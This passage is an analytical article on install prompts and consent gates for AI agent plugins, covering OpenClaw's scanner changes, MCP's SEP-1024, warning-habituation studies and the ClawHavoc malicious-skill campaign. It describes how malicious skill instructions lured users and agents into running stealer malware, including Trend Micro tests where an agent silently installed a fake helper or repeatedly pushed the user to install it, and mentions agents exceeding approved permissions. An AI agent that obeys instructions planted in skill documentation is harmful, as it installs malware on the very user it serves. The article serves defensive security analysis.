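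Version 2026.3.31 made the scan fail closed, so critical findings and failed scans stopped the install. OpenClaw's maintainers listed this as a breaking change in the release notes and warned that plugins that used to install might need an override such as `--dangerously-force-unsafe-install`.

An override was hard to avoid, because a scanner that looks for dangerous code will also catch many honest plugins, which routinely run commands and send data over the network. Without an override, users could not have installed those plugins. But it was just as useful to a malicious author, who could put the override flag in the plugin's installation instructions and call the warning a false alarm. The flag's ugly name at least made that harder to pass off as routine.

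In June the maintainers removed the scanner. The Chinese-language site ai-neican (2026) attributes the change to pull request #89516. By its account, a scanner with rules fixed by the vendor can't suit every production environment, so each operator should decide what to allow. This account is secondhand, and some of the reasoning may be the site's own. Operators now make that decision through the install policy. OpenClaw kept a list of banned dependencies, which still stops an install.

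The old flag then had nothing left to override. OpenClaw still accepts it, so old scripts keep working, but prints a notice that the flag is obsolete.

The argument for operator policies is good for companies with staff who can write and maintain a policy program, but weaker for someone running OpenClaw at home, who probably won't write one. Between the scanner's removal and version 2026.8.1, a user without a policy who installed from npm or a git repository had neither a built-in code scan nor a source confirmation.

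Version 2026.8.1 filled part of that gap. Change #102197 made OpenClaw require acknowledgement for arbitrary sources, so that the first install from one "stops for explicit review". Change #116489 added the reviewed acknowledgement of policy warnings. The March version stopped an install because of something in the code or a failed scan, while the August version stops it because of where the code came from. An attacker can't avoid the new prompt by rewriting the plugin, as they might with a scanner, but the same prompt appears for Ruben's tide calendar and for a password-stealing plugin from another repository.

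The same release removed ClawHub's second risk gate, a prompt that a "Review" result had triggered in addition to the ordinary confirmation. The maintainers also removed the old acknowledgement from their phone apps.

The release notes describe this change but give no reason for it. The maintainers may have thought that a second prompt would add little for users who were about to confirm the install anyway, though that depends on whether people read such prompts. The new source prompt is less targeted, because it appears for every plugin from an arbitrary source, while the old gate responded to evidence about a particular release. Part of the old gate remains in the install policy, where the request to type the plugin's name uses the same wording as the prompt for suspicious ClawHub releases.

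### One question for MCP servers

Developers of other agents have faced a simpler version of the problem. Many MCP clients, the programs that connect to MCP servers, let users add a server by clicking a button or link. The link contains the server's configuration, which for a local server includes the command that starts it.

Microsoft's code editor VS Code used to add the server and run its command as soon as the user clicked Install Server, as Den Delimarsky described in *Visual Studio Code And The MCP Installation Prompt* (den.dev, 2025). A user who clicked a malicious link by accident would have run the attacker's command without seeing it. VS Code's developers then added a dialog that shows the command and waits for approval.

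Delimarsky (2025), in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, proposed making such a dialog mandatory for every client with one-click installation of local servers. The proposal, numbered SEP-1024, dates from July 2025 and now has final status. Before running any command to install or configure a local server, a client must do four things:

1. Show a clear consent dialog.
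2. Require explicit approval through an action such as clicking a button.
3. Let the user cancel.
4. Stop if the user refuses or doesn't answer.

The dialog must show the exact command "without truncation", with all its arguments and a warning that it may be dangerous. Otherwise, an attacker could hide the harmful part of a command beyond the edge of the box. OpenClaw addresses the same problem with a length limit, and won't ask about a warning that is too long to show. SEP-1024 sets no maximum, so a client can comply by displaying a command so long that hardly anyone could follow it.

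The proposal cites VS Code and Cursor, an AI code editor, as products that already had consent dialogs. It doesn't include a reference implementation that developers could copy or test against. It also doesn't apply to servers that users have already installed or to servers that someone adds by editing a configuration file.

A dialog can require a click but can't make users read the command, so Delimarsky overstates the rule's effect when he writes that it forces users to consciously review commands. His list of remaining risks is more realistic. Users may approve a malicious command despite the warning, a skilled attacker may write one that looks legitimate, and developers may implement the dialog badly. In his post about VS Code, he notes more bluntly that the prompt does nothing to stop the command once the user clicks Install.

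SEP-1024 requires a client to show the user the command it is about to run, whereas OpenClaw asks Ruben about a repository before downloading anything. But the command for a local server often just fetches a package and starts it, so the user sees the package's name and none of its code. SEP-1024 also has no counterpart to OpenClaw's install policy. The user makes the whole decision, and the proposal doesn't require clients to let an administrator overrule it.

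The third of Delimarsky's risks later turned up in VS Code. NHIMG's *VS Code MCP install dialog flaw exposes agent identity risk* reports that Oasis Security found the dialog showed five fields of a server's configuration but also saved five hidden ones, which an attacker could use to run code after a single click. The settings that can be hidden this way include environment variables, which can change how a program behaves without changing the command that starts it. SEP-1024 requires clients to show the command with "all arguments and parameters", but it doesn't mention environment variables.

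## Do people read install warnings before they accept them?

Users can click a button in a consent dialog or type a plugin's name without reading the text first. Researchers studied whether people read such warnings on phones and in browsers long before people were installing plugins for agents. In a study of phone apps, the closest case to a plugin prompt, about one person in six looked at what the app was asking for. Some browser warnings were much more effective, and users turned back from one of them more than 90% of the time.

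### Phones and browsers

Android phones used to show a permission page after the user pressed Download. It listed what the app could reach, such as contacts or text messages, and the user had to accept everything or cancel. The page was much like OpenClaw's request for capability consent, except that Android enforced the list. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) studied how people used the page.

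Researchers surveyed 308 Android users, recruited through advertisements inside apps, about what they had looked at before their last download. Only 17.5% chose "permissions". People tend to exaggerate how careful they are, so the researchers also watched 25 people install apps on their own phones. Each person had to find a coupon app and explain their choice aloud, and after they passed the permission page, a researcher asked what had been on it. Of the 24 people included in this part of the analysis, four had looked at the permissions, ten hadn't looked but knew the page listed them, and ten didn't know the list existed.

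Three of the ten participants who knew about the list said they used to read it but had stopped. People pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, an effect called habituation. About 90% of apps triggered the permission page, so users could learn almost nothing about an app's risk from seeing it. One participant used to worry about apps that requested her location, but so many did that she gradually stopped caring.

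Even people who read the list of permissions often misunderstood it. Of 302 people who answered three multiple-choice questions about permissions, eight got all three right. Respondents who said they had looked at permissions got 30% of the questions right, compared with 19% for everyone else.

Still, a fifth of the people in the lab study could describe a particular time when they had cancelled an install because of permissions. Most participants also read other users' reviews, and Felt and colleagues suggested that the careful minority could use reviews to warn everyone else. That could work for a popular plugin, but it wouldn't help the first people to install a new one.

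*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reported more encouraging results for browser warnings. The study covered 25.4 million warnings shown in the spring and early summer of 2013 to Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share their data. The table shows how often users clicked past each kind of warning.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
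| The site may be a phishing page | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't verify the site's identity (an SSL warning) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Nearly half of the people who clicked past Chrome's SSL warning did so within 1.5 seconds, barely enough time to read a sentence, which suggests that many didn't read it. The same share of those who turned back did so within 3.5 seconds. Some of the people who clicked through may have read the warning and decided it was wrong.

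Chrome users were also most likely to click past the errors they saw most often. The most common error accounted for 56% of SSL warnings, and users clicked past it 82% of the time. Expired certificates accounted for 18%, and users clicked past those 57% of the time. Chrome also repeated its warning on every visit, while Firefox saved a user's exceptions by default, so some of the gap between the browsers may come from people returning to the same few sites.

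Requiring an extra click didn't seem to make people more likely to heed a warning. Chrome users had to click twice to get past a malware or phishing warning and Firefox users only once, yet Chrome users continued past the warnings more often. Akhawe and Felt suspected that people make one decision and then click through any remaining steps. If that is right, Ruben may have decided whether to install tide-table before he reaches OpenClaw's second question, even though each question covers something different.

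Technical skill may not make people much more careful either. Linux users, who the researchers assumed were more technical on average, clicked past Firefox's phishing warnings 35% of the time, compared with 9% for Windows users. Linux gives no extra protection against phishing, so they had no obvious reason to be less careful. People who install agent plugins from a command line probably have more in common with the Linux users.

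### Making people handle the important fact

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested dialogs that prevented people from continuing until they had dealt with the most important fact. They hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, supposedly to review online games. The researchers secretly ran one of the game sites, which asked for a browser plugin and then showed a fake Windows install dialog. Some people saw "Microsoft" as the publisher, and others saw "Miicr0s0ft". The dialog reached 2,277 people, each of whom saw one of 12 designs.

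With the ordinary dialog, 63% of people installed the plugin from the real publisher and 61% installed it from the fake one, even though the false name was on the screen.

Another design made people retype the publisher's name before they could install. Only 32% then installed from the fake publisher, while 60% still installed from the real one, so the typing didn't simply discourage all installs. A moving highlight with a five-second wait worked about as well. But a small pop-up that asked people to check the publisher and click OK had little effect, and 55% of those who saw it installed from the fake publisher.

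Some people noticed the false name and installed the fake plugin anyway. Of the 31 people in the retyping group who installed it, 23 could later pick out the name from a list. In earlier trials, people who noticed a false name and continued anyway often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

A second experiment, with 573 people, tested requests for file access. With the ordinary dialog, 41 of 81 people let a game read everything on their computer, compared with two of 28 who had to type out the permission. This time typing also reduced acceptance of a harmless request, from 57% with the ordinary dialog to 23%. The groups were small, but forced typing can evidently drive away some of honest developers' users.

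The third experiment tested whether these designs still worked after repetition. People spent five minutes answering the same dialog as many times as they could. One line in it showed how many dialogs they had dismissed, and only the "yes" option worked. After many repetitions, the line changed to an instruction to choose "no".

Only 14% of people shown the plain dialog followed the new instruction the first time, and 61% never did. Yellow text on a black background had reduced installs from the fake publisher in the first experiment, but after repetition it did no better than the plain dialog, at 15%. Designs that made people wait or interact held up far better, with between 43% and 73% following the instruction the first time. Retyping the instruction worked best, though more than a quarter of the people who had to do so still didn't follow it the first time. The task was dull, lasted five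 minutes and had nothing at stake, so the results can't show what happens after a year of real prompts.

In his doctoral thesis, Bravo-Lillo (2014) blamed habituation on the overuse of dialogs. Making users retype text might slow habituation, but it would also make constant prompts more tiresome.

OpenClaw's install policy also makes users type something, but the name Ruben types, "tide-table", has nothing to do with why the policy program flagged the plugin. In the experiment, people had to type the words that revealed the fake, and the researchers had disabled pasting. Ruben can probably copy the name from the line above. Having him type the repository owner's name would be closer to the design that worked, at least when the danger lies in who published the plugin.

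### What users of agents do

Studies of agent users are newer and much smaller. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, asked 16 people how they handled permission prompts from AI assistants. Three said they read them carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to make the prompts stop. The answer scale ran from "never" to "always", so some of the 13 may do this only occasionally.

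An agent shows these prompts before it uses a tool. Each approval covers one action unless the user chooses "Always Allow", which also approves later uses of that tool, whatever the agent does with it. Someone who chooses "Always Allow" for a file-search tool so the agent can find a price list has also allowed it to search their home folder.

The researchers built an alternative called ConLeash, which sits between the agent and its MCP servers. A language model classifies each request by what the request reads and changes, where the results go and how sensitive the data is. The user can then approve searches in a single project folder, for example. ConLeash allows later requests within that limit and asks again about any that go beyond it. Users can also set rules in plain language that later approvals don't override, such as never sending a tax form to anyone.

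Each of the 16 participants worked through three recorded tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary prompts. They granted lasting but limited permissions in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, and chose "Always Allow" in 13.3% of their decisions with ordinary prompts. ConLeash let 41.9% of requests through without a prompt because an earlier approval covered them, and 15 participants preferred it.

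The 13.3% is surprisingly low for a group in which 13 of 16 people said they used "Always Allow" to get rid of prompts. A researcher watched each session over video, which may have made people more careful than usual. Some of the tasks included harmful requests, but the results don't include how often participants refused them. The results show that people will choose narrower permissions when they can, but not that people get better at spotting danger.

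In a separate test, the researchers replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers. By their count, the agents went beyond what the user had approved 291 times. ConLeash caught 278 of these, while a standing approval for the tool would have caught none. The researchers labelled the sessions using their own definition of a limit, which probably favoured ConLeash.

ConLeash would do little against a malicious plugin. A malicious local server can read files directly, without making a request that ConLeash would see, and ConLeash's threat model excludes malicious servers.

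Song, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Protocol*, built a mock catalogue of 13 MCP servers, four of them malicious, and asked 20 people to pick servers for a travel-planning agent. Fifteen picked at least one malicious server.

Almost a third of the servers in the study's catalogue were malicious. Participants chose about three servers each, and someone who picked three at random would have a 71% chance of getting at least one malicious server. The study therefore doesn't show how often people install malware from a real catalogue. It does suggest that these participants' judgement gave them little or no protection, but they knew the catalogue was a simulation, so they had less reason to be careful.

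The researchers then revealed that four of the servers were malicious and asked participants to find them. One person found all four, and eight found none. The six people with security roles found 2.2 on average, compared with 0.7 for the other 14, but one of the six found none. Most participants had tried reading the source code, which few users will do before an ordinary install.

Nine of the 20 people interviewed said they stopped examining warnings and permission requests after the first few uses. One developer with a security background said he might check "the first couple of times" and then approve everything by default. Five habitually turned on automatic approval.

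Automatic approval also appears often in accounts of actual damage. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. Most described real harm or a working attack, and the rest described weaknesses. They counted user review as a contributing cause in 105 reports. In 80 reports the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt hadn't made clear what the command would do. Some reports fell into both groups.

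These reports can't show how often prompts fail, because people may well complain online about losing a folder but have nothing to report when they read a prompt and click "no". The reports do show that lost files and leaked passwords can follow when people stop checking, and that people often stop by switching off the prompts.

People can also read carefully but check the wrong thing. In their classroom exercise, Wen and colleagues noticed that students tended to call a skill safe once they had found nothing wrong with its script. Before the exercise, the researchers asked 11 students what they would check before approving a new tool or skill. Seven said they would rely on other people's judgement, such as reviews or the software's source, and only one mentioned reading a skill's instructions.

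After the exercise, all 11 students said they could decide what should happen before someone installs a skill, up from six before it. The researchers didn't collect the students' worksheets, so they couldn't check whether the students' decisions improved as much as their confidence.

### From action prompts to install prompts

None of these agent studies tested how people respond to a prompt like OpenClaw's source warning. With only 16 participants, the share who read prompts carefully is also very uncertain. The researchers recruited them through university mailing lists and LinkedIn, so they weren't a random sample of agent users. Even in a random sample, three out of 16 would be consistent with a true figure anywhere from about 4% to 46%.

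Self-reports can be wrong in either direction. On Android, the survey and observations agreed almost exactly, at about 17%, but in *Options, Not Clicks*, people's accounts of using "Always Allow" didn't match what they did in front of a researcher. The interviews are better evidence that prompt fatigue exists than of how common it is.

Action prompts also appear much more often than install prompts. An agent may use dozens of tools within minutes, while its user may install one plugin a month, so people may take install prompts more seriously than the agent studies suggest. But Bravo-Lillo and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Kim and Wogalter, in which a new warning design made people more alert, but they became habituated again when the old design returned. If an agent's install prompt looks like its prompt to run a command, users may well answer both in the same way.

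An install prompt also appears after the user has chosen a plugin and asked for it, when they are already inclined to say yes. The Android users had also just pressed Download, so the 17% who looked at permissions is probably the best available guide to how many people read an install prompt, but it is rough because it comes from phones in 2011. The Android study also did not test what happens when an attacker has told the user to expect the warning.

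### One true warning in 627

Suppose researchers have checked 98,380 skills and confirmed that 157 are malicious. If a framework warns about every install, and users install each skill equally often, about 626 of every 627 warnings are false alarms.

Ruben installs 20 skills a year, so he would come across a malicious one about once every 31 years. Checking a skill properly takes him ten minutes, so he would spend about 105 hours on checks for every malicious skill he encountered. If his checks caught only half of them, each catch would take 209 hours, or more than five working weeks. Unless a malicious skill would do him more harm than losing that much time, ignoring the warnings is a reasonable habit, not a sign that he is lazy or misunderstands the risk.

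The loss would be greater for some people. If a thief stole Ruben's work passwords, his employer could easily lose more than 209 hours of work. But Ruben has less reason to check than his employer would like, because he would spend the ten minutes checking and his employer would suffer most of the loss.

The confirmed count is a lower bound because it leaves out malicious skills that researchers haven't recognised. Even if the true number were ten times as high, only one in 63 of the warnings Ruben sees would be right. The chance that a warning is right also depends on what people install. Someone who sticks to well-known skills probably faces less risk than average, but an attacker who promotes a malicious skill could make it much more popular than the average skill.

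Warning only about riskier skills makes each warning more likely to concern a malicious one. If a scanner flags 90% of the malicious skills, or 141 of the 157, the value of its warnings depends mostly on how many harmless skills it also flags.

| When the user sees a warning | Warnings | Correct warnings | Share that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every install | 98,380 | 157 | 1 in 627 |
| When a scanner that wrongly flags 5% of harmless skills finds a problem | 5,052 | 141 | 1 in 36 |
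| When a scanner that wrongly flags 1% of harmless skills finds a problem | 1,123 | 141 | 1 in 8 |

With the better scanner, Ruben would see a warning about once in 88 installs, or roughly once every four years. He would have little chance to get used to the warnings, and one in eight would be correct, so ten minutes of checking would be easy to justify.

The drawback is that 16 malicious skills now get no warning, and users may assume that a skill without one is safe. But if hardly anyone reads a warning that appears at every install, that warning wouldn't have stopped many people from installing those 16.

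The browser figures fit this pattern. Users of both browsers clicked past SSL warnings much more often than malware and phishing warnings. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, while many SSL warnings appeared for harmless sites with badly configured certificates. The warnings also differed in wording and appearance, so false alarms may explain only part of the gap.

When an attack is certain, browsers show an error page that the user can't bypass, much as OpenClaw refuses a release that ClawHub has blocked. This leaves prompts for uncertain cases, where the user may have information that the software lacks.

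OpenClaw's source warning is closer to the first row of the table, and ClawHub's "Review" verdict is closer to the other two. Before making the "Review" notice stop the install again, OpenClaw's maintainers would need to know how often ClawHub gives that verdict to harmless plugins. If it does so for 1% of them, users might learn to take the prompt seriously, but at 20%, only about one warning in 140 would be correct.

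## Can a warning stop a user who has been talked into installing something?

Most people in those experiments had nobody telling them how to interpret the warning. In a socially engineered install, an attacker deceives the user into willingly installing malware, and may also tell them which warnings to expect. A warning can still work if it appears before the harmful step and shows the user something that doesn't fit the attacker's story. In the ClawHavoc campaign against OpenClaw's users, the harmful step nearly always took place outside OpenClaw, where its installer couldn't show a warning.

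### The ClawHavoc campaign

The earliest malicious skill recorded in *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, appeared on ClawHub on 27 January 2026. A few more followed over the next two days. Mass uploads began on 31 January, when seven accounts started publishing malicious skills, eventually 386 in total.

Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026), which gave the campaign its name, describes an audit of all 2,857 skills then on the registry. An OpenClaw agent helped, and the researcher Oren Yomtov validated every finding. They found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which seemed to come from a single campaign.

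The attackers presented the skills as tools OpenClaw's users might well want, such as ones for summarising YouTube videos, connecting to Google Workspace or tracking cryptocurrency wallets. Another 29 had names close or identical to that of ClawHub's own command-line tool. Their documentation ran to hundreds of lines, and Antiy suspects the attackers had AI write it.

That documentation had a prerequisites section with instructions to install a helper program before using the skill. Windows users had to download a password-protected archive from GitHub and run the program inside. The instructions included the password, but virus scanners couldn't inspect the archive without it. Mac users had to copy a command from a text-sharing site and paste it into Terminal, the Mac's command-line app. The command fetched a script, which fetched the malware. It also printed an official-looking web address,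 in some versions an Apple one, but never contacted it.

On Macs, the malware was a version of Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, Telegram chats and the keys that developers use to log in to servers. It also shows a fake system dialog for entering the Mac's password, according to Trend Micro, a security company that analysed two samples.

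The number of victims is unknown. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports 7,743 downloads of one fake ClawHub tool, and Antiy counted 14,285 downloads of 60 skills from another account. Some of those downloads may have come from researchers or automated programs, and some users must have installed a skill without following its setup instructions.

### Why the totals differ

Other researchers were counting malicious skills at the same time. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) focuses on one prolific account, hightower6eu, while OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) lists the skills by publisher.

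| Who counted | Date in 2026 | What they counted | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub | 341 |
| VirusTotal | Early February | Skills from hightower6eu alone | 314 |
| OpenSourceMalware | 3 February | Skills from seven accounts | 386, including 354 from hightower6eu |
| Antiy | 5 February | Every package in ClawHub's history | 1,184, including 677 from hightower6eu |
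| Koi | 16 February | More than 10,700 skills on ClawHub | 824 |

Antiy's count reached 1,184 eleven days before Koi's reached 824, so the figures 341, 824 and 1,184 don't show steady growth. Antiy's count is probably higher because it includes packages that ClawHub had already removed. It also includes 390 packages from an account that doesn't appear in OpenSourceMalware's list. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) presents the three figures as steady growth and mistakenly credits Koi's 824 to Bitdefender.

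Malicious skills more than doubled between Koi's two counts, but their share of the ClawHub registry fell from 12% to under 8% because the registry grew faster. Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, cites a Bitdefender estimate of about 17%, which covers only the skills Bitdefender analysed in the platform's first few weeks.

The attack was less varied than any of these totals suggests. The hightower6eu account published 28 copies of one fake updater, each with a different string of random characters after its name. Publishing so many copies probably raised the chance that a search would find one and that some would survive a clean-up.

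The estimate that one skill in 627 is malicious comes from a January search of two registries other than ClawHub, reported in *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Liu, Chen and colleagues counted a skill as malicious only after running it in a sandbox and reviewing what it did, so they may have missed some that relied on a person to follow written instructions. On ClawHub at the start of February, about one skill in eight was malicious. A warning on every ClawHub install would therefore have been right often enough to deserve attention that week, at least for someone choosing skills at random. But OpenClaw exempts ClawHub from its source warning.

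### Would a source warning have appeared?

Suppose that on 1 February Ruben had looked for a skill to summarise videos and picked one of the malicious ones. The table shows the attack on a Mac step by step under OpenClaw's current rules, although OpenClaw had no source confirmation in February.

| What Ruben does | Where it happens | Would OpenClaw warn about the source? |
|---|---|---|
| Installs the skill | OpenClaw, from ClawHub | No, because it trusts ClawHub |
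| Reads that he needs a helper program | The skill's documentation | No, because he is only reading |
| Copies the command | A text-sharing site | No |
| Pastes and runs it | Terminal | No |
| Types his Mac password | A dialog shown by the malware | No |
| Lets the program control Finder, the Mac's file manager | A macOS prompt | No |

If OpenClaw had prompted Ruben about ClawHub at the first step, he might have turned back and never seen the setup instructions. That step was the only point at which OpenClaw could have warned him about a source. The skill it installed contained little more than text, and the malware arrived by another route, so the attackers didn't have to defeat OpenClaw's installer.

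Of Koi's 341 skills, 338 relied on someone running a program or command from elsewhere. The other three worked without this step. Two hid a backdoor in working code, and one, posing as a weather tool, stole the file where OpenClaw kept its passwords for online services. An installer that examined the code could have caught those three.

macOS has its own check, Gatekeeper, which normally blocks downloaded apps from unknown developers. When Trend Micro tested the malware with a macOS security tool, the tool rejected it. But Koi found that the attackers' script removed the marks macOS puts on downloaded files before it started the program. Gatekeeper uses those marks to decide what to check, so it probably never got to apply the right answer.

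The last prompt in the table was a genuine one from macOS, but Trend Micro points out that OpenClaw users may already have granted the permission. An agent that manages files has a legitimate use for it.

Ruben might not have needed to paste anything, because the agent reads the skill's instructions too. In Trend Micro's tests with the model GPT-4o, OpenClaw either installed the fake helper silently or repeatedly prompted the user to install it. With Claude Opus 4.5, the agent detected the trick and stopped. Trend Micro doesn't say how many times it ran each test, and both models are old. Still, a request from the user's own assistant may be more persuasive than the same request in a stranger's documentation.

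### What a gate can do about each lure

An acknowledgement gate can help even if the user has been deceived, though how much depends on the lure. It stops software from installing silently and makes the user pause. It can also show a fact that contradicts the attacker's story and leave a record for whoever cleans up afterwards.

If a skill's setup instructions list a helper program as a fake prerequisite, a warning shown when the user installs the skill comes too early to help much, because the user hasn't yet been asked to install the program. The warning would be more useful if it told the user what the setup instructions ask for. VirusTotal's Code Insight, which uses a language model to summarise what a skill does, could supply this. For one of the fake Yahoo Finance skills, no antivirus engine raised a flag, but Code Insight reported that the skill told users to download and run code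 from an untrusted source. "This skill asks you to run a program from somewhere else" would be a much better warning than one about where the skill came from.

OpenClaw's install records can show which skills a user installed, but not whether the user then ran the command. OpenSourceMalware advised Mac users to look for it in their shell's history, a file that lists past commands.

For PromptArmor's *Hijacking Claude Code via Injected Marketplace Plugins*, researchers set up a GitHub account that looked like Anthropic's and hosted a Claude Code marketplace on it. They didn't need to promote it, because a third-party site searches GitHub every hour and lists any new marketplaces it finds. The site already listed marketplaces from other accounts imitating Anthropic.

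During the test, several people invited the fake account to collaborate on GitHub projects, including a private one. Some of these people presumably thought they were dealing with Anthropic. The researchers don't report how many strangers installed the plugin, if any, so the test shows that the disguise was plausible but not how often it would work.

A prompt that only repeats the source's name may help the impostor. Anthropic's real GitHub account is `anthropics`, and one imitation was `anthropics-claude`. A user who doesn't know the real name will see "anthropic" in the prompt and feel reassured. Claude Code could instead warn users that Anthropic doesn't run the marketplace, since Anthropic knows which accounts it owns. Detecting imitations of other companies would be harder, because the installer would need a reliable list of their accounts.

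Li and colleagues point out that when users can't verify who published a skill, popularity is the only sign of quality they have. They describe a test in which the security company Mitiga published a software-testing skill and inflated its download count and reputation score. The skill then copied a developer's entire codebase. Li and colleagues also write that the ClawHavoc attackers inflated their downloads and ratings, though Koi's account doesn't mention this.

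An attacker can also earn a real download count with harmless files. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a copy of Paperclip, a popular AI tool. The copy's skills were clean when they started gathering installs on the registry skills.sh on 5 July 2026. On 11 July the attacker added malicious setup instructions, and the skills ranked eighth on the registry's trending list that day. By 2 August the skills' counters added up to more than 1.7 million installs. That total isn't a count of victims, because it includes repeat installs and installs from before the skills became malicious.

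A gate that showed the install count would have made these skills look safer. The date of the latest change would have been more useful, especially if shown with the number of installs since then. Even a recent change is only a reason for caution, because honest developers often update popular skills.

The one-click link is the lure that gates handle best. VS Code's consent dialog for MCP servers protects people who click by accident or think the link will open a web page. Macs similarly ask before opening downloaded software for the first time because, according to Apple's *Review Gatekeeper security technology and runtime protection*, users may think they are opening an ordinary data file.

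The dialog protects users much less when they want the server and believe the attacker's description of it. Delimarsky warns that people get used to running any command labelled as an MCP server. He adds that attackers can spread install links through ordinary documentation and social media, where an install button looks normal.

### Explaining the warning away

An attacker can install OpenClaw, see which prompts appear and write installation instructions to match. For a plugin in a git repository, the instructions might say that OpenClaw shows a warning for everything outside ClawHub and that the user should confirm it. The claim about when the warning appears is close to the truth, and a user who has installed from git before will remember seeing the same warning for harmless plugins.

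The ClawHavoc attackers wrote warnings of their own. In some skills, OpenSourceMalware found large boxed notices about a "critical requirement", which was the malware. The notices appeared in the setup instructions, the troubleshooting section and the summary. Someone who had learned to take warnings seriously might have been more likely to obey these.

Specific facts in a warning are harder for an attacker to explain away. Snyk pointed out that the fake ClawHub tool, which looked like a critical system tool, came from a new account with no history in the community. If the installer had shown that the account was new and didn't belong to ClawHub's maintainers, users would have had reason to doubt the attacker's story. The same facts wouldn't look suspicious if the attacker posed as a hobbyist with a first project. An attacker can also prepare an account months ahead, though that takes more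 effort than writing another paragraph of instructions.

Technical knowledge may not protect people from this kind of story. Antiy argues that engineers are especially vulnerable because they routinely install extra components to get AI tools working, while a beginner might not be able to open a command line. Antiy gives no figures, but its claim is consistent with the browser study in which Linux users clicked past more phishing warnings than Windows users.

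### What happened when Apple made the gate harder

Apple's changes to macOS show how attackers respond when a warning becomes harder to bypass. Users could once override Gatekeeper by Control-clicking an app and choosing to open it, and criminals included this step in their instructions. In August 2024, Apple confirmed that macOS Sequoia had removed the shortcut (MacRumors, *macOS Sequoia Makes It Harder to Override Gatekeeper Security*, 2024). Users now had to open System Settings and "review security information" before running a blocked app. That phrase suggests Apple wanted people to stop and look, but it explains little.

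Attackers soon changed the instructions they gave victims. 9to5Mac described malware related to Atomic Stealer that still came in a disk image, but the victim was now told to open Terminal instead of right-clicking the app. The article's author thought the change would reduce infections but called this speculation. By 2025, criminals were also getting people to paste commands into Terminal, a method that can bypass Gatekeeper altogether, according to Trend Micro's *An MDR Analysis of the AMOS Stealer Campaign*. ClawHavoc used the same method a few months later.

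Apple later began blocking commands that could be harmful when users paste them into Terminal. MacRumors' *Apple Details Terminal Anti-Scam Warning in macOS* (2026) dates the change to March 2026, with macOS 26.4, so Ruben would not have seen it in February. The warning explains that scammers often encourage people to paste such commands, and it lists where the instructions appear, including websites and "chat agents". Apple says in *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* that the block is meant to keep users from being tricked into running a command they didn't expect, but users can still choose Paste Anyway.

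The macOS warning about pasted commands is better than one that calls a source untrusted, because it describes the trick itself. A user who has just copied a command from a website may recognise what is happening. But the attacker can say that macOS shows the message for any complicated command, and a developer who often pastes commands may believe it. The warning also depends on someone pasting the command, so it won't appear if an agent runs the command itself, as OpenClaw could in Trend Micro's tests.

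Some attackers avoided Terminal. AppleInsider's *Mac Script Editor becomes new entry point for ClickFix malware* describes an attack that the security company Jamf found after Apple added the warning. (ClickFix scams get people to run a harmful command themselves, often as a supposed repair.) A web page opened Script Editor, another app that comes with every Mac, with the attacker's script ready to run. The victim no longer had to paste anything, so the steps were easier to follow than before.

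Attackers also still use pasted commands. Group-IB's *ClickLock Stealer macOS Malware* describes a program that probably spreads through ClickFix pages and that appeared on VirusTotal on 9 June 2026, three months after the warning was introduced. Microsoft has tracked a campaign that hides such commands in blog posts offering Mac help, such as how to free up disk space.

None of these reports compares infections before and after Apple's changes, so they can't show how many people the changes protected. Attackers probably wouldn't have rewritten their instructions if the old ones still worked as well, which suggests that each change lost them some victims, though the share could have been large or small. The reports also come from researchers looking for new methods, so they would notice attackers who adapted and miss any who gave up.

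Attackers on ClawHub may similarly have changed their skills to avoid malware scans. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026), OpenClaw announced in February that VirusTotal would scan every skill published there. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* describes skills that kept the harmful command out of their own files and sent users to a polished website posing as the official OpenClaw tool. Trend Micro found that VirusTotal had labelled one such skill benign. However, ClawHavoc was already using outside sites before the announcement.

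### Delays and mandatory signatures

In March 2026, Google announced a plan to make Android users wait a day before they can first install apps from developers it hasn't verified. They would also have to restart the phone, which ends any call with a scammer. Google's rationale, which is not a measured result, is that scammers depend on urgency and often coach their victims through each step.

Nobody was on the phone hurrying ClawHavoc's victims, so a delay would have helped mainly by giving researchers time to find the malware. The time needed varied widely in the July campaign that Zenity Labs studied. The attacker uploaded two malicious packages to PyPI, the main public registry for Python code, and researchers identified each within two hours. An installer that waited a day and then checked for reports could have refused both. But the attacker's malicious skills stayed on skills.sh for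 three weeks, so a one-day wait would not have helped most of the people who installed them.

Mozilla eventually stopped most Firefox users from installing extensions it hadn't signed. It announced the signing requirement in February 2015 because some extensions were changing people's home pages and search settings or inserting advertisements without consent. Firefox began warning about unsigned extensions that August and blocked them by default in December. In August 2016, Mozilla removed the setting that let users of the standard version turn the block off, so an attacker could no longer get past it by persuading them to change that setting.

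OpenClaw's equivalent would be to refuse any plugin or skill that ClawHub hadn't approved. This would stop the installer from installing a malicious plugin from a stranger's git repository, but it would also lock out honest developers like the one who wrote Ruben's tide calendar. It would have stopped ClawHavoc only if ClawHub had rejected the skills, and in January almost anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish there. It also wouldn't stop a user from running a command they found on a website.

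## What happens when the prompt does not say what it authorises?

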